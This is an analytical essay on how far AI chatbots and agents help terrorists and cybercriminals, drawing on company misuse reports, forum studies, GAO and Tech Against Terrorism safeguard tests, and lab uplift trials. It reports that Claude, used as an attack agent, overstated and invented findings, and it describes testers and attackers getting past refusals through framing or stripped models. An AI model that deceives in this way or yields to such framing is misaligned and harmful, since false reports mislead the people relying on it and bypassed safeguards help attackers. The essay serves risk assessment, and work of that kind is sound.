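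The same logs can also help catch people who are plotting attacks. In a Florida case that became public in August 2026, OpenAI referred a user to the FBI. It had not reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter before her attack. A fair estimate of how much chatbots help attackers would subtract the attacks that chat logs prevented. Nobody has published such an estimate, and prevented attacks are hard to count because some of the people companies report would never have carried one out. Company logs also don't cover people who run an AI model on their own computers.

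### Anthropic's cyberattack reports and their critics

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made larger claims than OpenAI. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data and extort the owners. According to BrainAI Pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), he attacked 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reported that he had automated nearly every part of the attacks. He even let the model choose which data to take and how much to demand. The ransom demands are a poor measure of the harm he did, though, because they don't show what the victims paid.

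In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. It used Claude as an AI agent, carrying out long chains of actions with little human direction. Claude performed up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that did not work, so people had to check its results.

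Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical evidence such reports normally include, like the addresses and files that let other defenders check their own networks for the same intruder. Without it, outsiders had to take the company's account on trust. The researchers also said the campaign was not very new, since hackers have automated their work for decades.

The complaint about evidence was fair. The two sides disagreed less about novelty than it seemed, because Anthropic had itself described the model as coordinating widely available open-source tools to achieve greater scale. The 90% figure is a share of steps, which vary enormously in importance, so it doesn't measure how much the model helped. Picking the thirty targets may count as a handful of steps and probing their networks as thousands. The model helped much less than 90% suggests if ordinary scripts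 could have done most of those thousands, but its help was considerable if the group would otherwise have needed ten more skilled people.

Anthropic's newer reports are better documented. In June 2026 Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they get AI to run a whole operation (orchestration), and no longer for their technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company released technical indicators for several of the cyberattacks and noted that Microsoft had independently described a method that one of the groups used.

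One of the September cases involved a single French-speaking hacktivist who, in the spring of 2026, broke into systems belonging to or serving European political organizations and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In a third, a team in China that included two undergraduates targeted around fifty organizations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic says none of these attackers used its most capable models.

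These cases support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," because the people involved were not beginners. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one member of their group had interned at a security company. The hacktivist built custom scanning software with Claude's help. Another group in the report appears to belong to Russian state espionage. These attackers seem to have gained the output of a much larger team, which is still worrying.

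Anthropic also treats uplift as the difference AI makes to an attack's speed, scale and depth. But it observes only attacks that used AI. For comparison, it relies on its investigators' judgment that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be taken as typical.

The September report also covers weapons, where the results were more modest. A cell in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The people in the report's weapons development cases already had the hardware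 and relevant expertise, so Claude sped up or replaced one part of a larger program.

In one of five biology cases, a researcher planning worrying experiments on bird flu could use only older, weaker models because safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited, mainly clerical help. A company that only wanted to advertise its product's power would probably have left out that assessment. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists in the five cases of intending harm.

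### What ordinary cybercriminals say

Company investigators look for the worst users they have, while Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked at ordinary ones. They searched an archive of underground forums for threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that mentioned AI-related terms. They selected 97,895 threads and closely analyzed about 3,200 of them. They later extended the search to July 10, 2026, and analyzed another 575.

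The researchers found plenty of excitement about AI but very little disruption. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and mostly kept using scripts other people had written. Experienced programmers saved time on routine work, much as programmers in legitimate jobs do. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new security flaw. Chatbots marketed specially to criminals were disappointing, and the apparent developers of one conceded that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals were already automating what they could.

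The forums also contain some good news about safeguards. From late 2024, users complained that methods for getting around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Juelich found that Boko Haram did get past safeguards, but an armed group with trainers and a dedicated unit may have little trouble with safeguards that frustrate individual forum users. Most of the fighters' use also predates those complaints.

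In the first half of 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, but Hughes and colleagues found that it took substantial expertise to get anything useful out of it. Many people announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers advise governments and companies not to panic.

That advice fits the people they studied. But open forums leave out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organizations and state hackers, who account for several of Anthropic's cases. Hughes and colleagues reply that if somebody had found a powerful new use for AI, tools and tutorials based on it would have appeared for sale on the forums. This is a good argument about profit-seeking criminals, but the French-speaking hacktivist had no obvious reason to sell anything. The forum study and Anthropic's reports are compatible if most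 criminals gain a little and a few capable ones gain a lot. A small average gain would then be less reassuring, because a few hackers can do most of the damage.

### An agent that does the work

A chatbot that answers questions leaves the work to the person asking. Livelsberger still had to buy the materials, assemble the device and drive it to the hotel, and he could have misunderstood, failed or changed his mind at any of those steps. An agent carries out the steps itself, so its help should be compared with other sources of labor, such as accomplices, hired hackers or ordinary automated scripts, rather than with other sources of information, as a chatbot's is. Showing that the information was already on the web therefore does not show how much an agent contributed.

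Time saved matters more here as well. Someone planning a single attack does no extra harm just by finishing his reading sooner, but a hacker can spend the saved hours on the next victim. A hacker who needs ten hours per target, works forty hours a week and succeeds half the time makes two break-ins a week. If an agent cuts his own work to one hour per target but its mistakes halve his success rate, he gets through forty targets and breaks into ten, five times as many as before.

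Claude's invented login details did not make the November 2025 campaign harmless, because a hacker loses only a few seconds on a failed login and can try again. A bomber whose instructions are wrong may not get another try. Evidence from hacking is therefore a poor guide to attacks like those in Las Vegas or Pirkkala, where a person still had to do every important step by hand.

Agents do give companies one advantage, because banning a user also stops the agent's work, whereas a chatbot's answer can't be taken back once it is given. But a ban doesn't always stop the work. The operator of a service that gave scientists covert access to Claude was back within days of losing its accounts, and the Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

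## Controlled tests and the argument that the information is freely available

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI defended ChatGPT by pointing out that the information it gave Livelsberger was already public. People who doubt that chatbots matter can say the same about most of the other attacks. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The facts the attacker got from the chatbot were already public.
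2. So the chatbot added nothing that the attacker could not have found without it.
3. So the uplift was negligible.

The first step is usually true. Anatomy books, gun forums and manuals on explosives were all around long before ChatGPT.

The second step is weaker, because "could have found" is ambiguous. Tax law is public, but many people who could read it pay an accountant instead. Uplift depends on what an attacker would actually have found with the patience and time he had. If he needs five facts from five manuals and gives up after the second manual, he won't have the other three facts, even though they are public.

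Critics of the argument add that a chatbot does more than retrieve facts. A search engine returns pages written for other readers, while a chatbot can select the few facts that matter to this user and combine facts from sources that don't mention each other. It can also correct a mistake in his plan or adapt its answer to the parts he has. It can do all this with published facts alone. If the account of the 3D-printed magazine in Tumbler Ridge is true, ChatGPT gave this kind of help there.

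The argument also depends on uplift coming from one decisive secret. Over months of conversation, a chatbot might instead clear up a dozen small misunderstandings and talk the user out of a few doubts. This kind of help is plausible but very hard to measure.

### Why skeptics are still skeptical

Skeptics can accept that chatbots make terrorists more efficient and still doubt that the tools make them much more capable, because a lack of information rarely stops an attack. The usual obstacles are a lack of materials, skill or nerve. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it has never shown a serious ability to use them. Most attackers use simpler weapons, such as knives, cars and guns, which need little explanation.

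Chatbots also make mistakes, and a beginner is the person least able to notice them.

The history of terrorism gives skeptics some support. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize a "technological determinism" that portrays extremists as quick and skilled adopters of every new technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI will probably reinforce existing trends rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

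But one of the trends CSIS lists is violence by people acting alone. If AI reinforces that trend, there will be more attacks, which would count as uplift even if each one looks like the attacks of ten years ago.

Terrorists' preference for simple tools is also a poor reason to expect them to ignore chatbots, which are cheap, easy to use and already on their phones. The fighters Juelich interviewed said Boko Haram had units dedicated to AI. Some models are "open-weight," which means anyone can download them and run them privately, and people have altered some of these so that they no longer refuse anything. When someone runs such a model privately, no company can read the conversation and call the police.

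So the argument from public information proves less than it seems to. The skeptics' better argument is that attackers also need materials, skill and nerve. Researchers can test how much a chatbot helps despite those limits, but many of the tests in the news measure something else.

### Tests of whether a chatbot will answer

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four gave information that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. Two produced plans for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each chatbot did so in less than 12 hours.

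In every case the chatbot refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got around these safeguards with common techniques. A real attacker would take more of a risk by persisting than GAO did, because a company that suspends an account may also report its owner.

GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new," but wrote that the chatbots could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." The figure of hours comes from the test. The comparison with weeks or months may well be right, but it seems to be an estimate, because GAO describes no second team that did the same job with a search engine.

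GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. This is good evidence that the plans were feasible on paper, but not that a frightened or confused person could carry one out or would have got stuck without the chatbot.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit, ran a larger test, described in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). It graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models, each to a single question in English with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. (The German broadcaster DW reports 32% of more than 2,300 requests.)

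Tech Against Terrorism counted 57% of the responses as full refusals. If none of those gave any help, about three quarters of the remaining responses did. Another 15% of all responses began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so counting how often models object would make them look safer than they are. Stating a research purpose, which takes no skill to fake, raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same.

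To decide whether a chatbot's answer beat a web search, the testers had an AI agent run the equivalent searches. They then compiled what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar amount of time, and graded the difference between that and the chatbot's answer. This is a real attempt at a baseline, and GAO describes nothing like it. But it compares two texts, and a better text makes an attacker more dangerous only if he understands it, trusts it and lacked exactly that information.

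The overall figure also depends on which models and questions were included. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, while the best-known chatbots run on closed ones. Two were versions that somebody had stripped of their safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, those two could account for up to seven percentage points of the overall figure. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. The overall figure counts all answers equally, although an answer about knives would have added little to the attack in Pirkkala and one about chemical weapons could matter a great deal.

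In October 2026 the same organization published results for more than 130 models. This time the headline figure counted models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In some prompts the user began by saying he was a terrorist, which makes the failures look especially bad.

But a model could fail by giving just "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject," or by scoring below 90 out of 100. That is a strict standard when a model faces hundreds of requests. A model that gives such an answer to one mass-casualty question in 500 has about a 45% chance of failing if testers ask it 300 of them. The strictness makes sense for a safety test, since an attacker may need only one good answer, but it makes "three in five failed" a poor measure of how often a user would get help.

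GAO's test and the benchmark are safeguard tests, like the reporters' reruns of Livelsberger's questions. They show that people can get dangerous answers out of chatbots, but neither measured whether people could use the answers to carry out a task.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In a controlled uplift study, researchers give people a task, let some use a chatbot and similar people use only the internet, and compare the results. Earlier studies of this kind, including 2024 studies by OpenAI and the research organization RAND, mostly tested planning on paper or looking things up. But in summer 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 beginners work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks.

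The participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that scientists use in gene therapy. Participants received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 also had the leading models from three companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several from OpenAI, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally screen such requests.

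*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested how many people would complete the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show much about whether chatbots help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than that. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

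The other results modestly favor the chatbots. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the chatbot group than in the internet group, so the chatbots seem to have helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

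When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbot may have made no difference or reduced the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Given the upper end of the range, they would probably have detected the effect if a chatbot had made beginners five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

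How the participants worked supports both sides of the argument about public information. Those with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the materials they requested were correct about as often as the other group's. For DNA assembly, the models frequently gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. The chatbots selected and combined information quickly, but they often made errors that a beginner couldn't recognize.

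Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. People who used their chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot users came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while the people without them grew more convinced that they were missing out.

### The same kind of beginner at a computer

Results look very different when the whole task can be done by typing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with chatbots could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which came out partway through the study. Active Site used models of roughly the same generation.

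Accuracy rose from about 5% without chatbots to over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. The improvement is still large and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Only ten people, none with a science background, answered most of the study's question sets, alternating between working with and without a chatbot. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer computing problems, usually one each. The researchers assigned only this second group at random.

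Beginners with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts couldn't use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The chatbots often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so a user who simply copied their answers might have gained more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people sometimes trusted the models too little. People in the laboratory also struggled to get the best out of their chatbots.

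On one of the study's eight sets, a virus design problem, chatbots gave no advantage. People without them scored 58% and people with them scored 53%. For this problem, the researchers had given every participant the published paper that contained the key method. This suggests that much of the benefit on the other sets came from finding the right source among all the public ones, which people overlook when they argue that public information makes chatbots redundant.

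It is only a suggestion, because on that problem the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. Zhang and colleagues also found signs that chatbots helped people correct major errors, so finding sources probably wasn't the whole benefit.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different skills. Answering a question about virology takes knowledge and reasoning, which a chatbot can supply in text. Keeping cells alive also takes clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. A chatbot can describe these skills, but the user still has to practice them. Building a weapon requires both kinds of work, so the gains on the computer tasks probably overstate how much a chatbot would help someone trying to build one.

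### From volunteers to attackers

Both results are hard to apply to real attacks, most obviously because the studies concern biology. None of the attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala, Windsor or Tumbler Ridge tried to make a virus, and the stabbing in Pirkkala required hardly any knowledge.

It is harder to judge how much chatbots help with explosives. They may make the most difference to tasks of medium difficulty, since everyone succeeds at the easy ones and almost nobody succeeds at the hardest, with or without help. In the laboratory trial, the clearest benefit was in growing cells, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at that task. Building a crude bomb might also be of medium difficulty. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the low completion rates in virology as reassurance about simpler weapons.

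The participants also differed from attackers in ways that are hard to correct for. They were volunteers whom Active Site paid by the hour, and they worked in a stocked laboratory with no need for secrecy. An attacker has to find his own materials without arousing suspicion, and nobody pays him to keep going after a setback. He may be more determined than the volunteers, or he may be psychotic, as Chail was. It isn't clear whether a chatbot would help such a person more or less than it helped the volunteers.

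These experiments also can't detect some of the most worrying effects. In the formula for expected harm, they measure only part of the chance that an attempt succeeds. They can't show whether chatbots lead more people to decide to attack, because every participant had already agreed to attempt the tasks. Chatbot users did start more of the laboratory tasks, which is suggestive, but starting an assigned task is very different from deciding to hurt someone. No ethics board would approve an experiment that properly tested whether chatbots affect that decision.

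Both studies used models from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held the beginners back, and people are getting more practice at using chatbots. On the other hand, participants in the laboratory trial used models without the safety filters that an ordinary user would face. In the computer study, though, nearly 90% of the people with chatbots showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, so the filters may not have made much difference for models of that generation.

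The internet-only baseline is also becoming outdated, because few people outside an experiment still search the web without seeing AI-written answers. Search engines now show these answers by default, and both teams had to keep them from participants in the internet-only group. An attacker who never opens a chatbot may still read an answer that a language model wrote, so comparing chatbots with ordinary web search today would hide part of what AI contributes.
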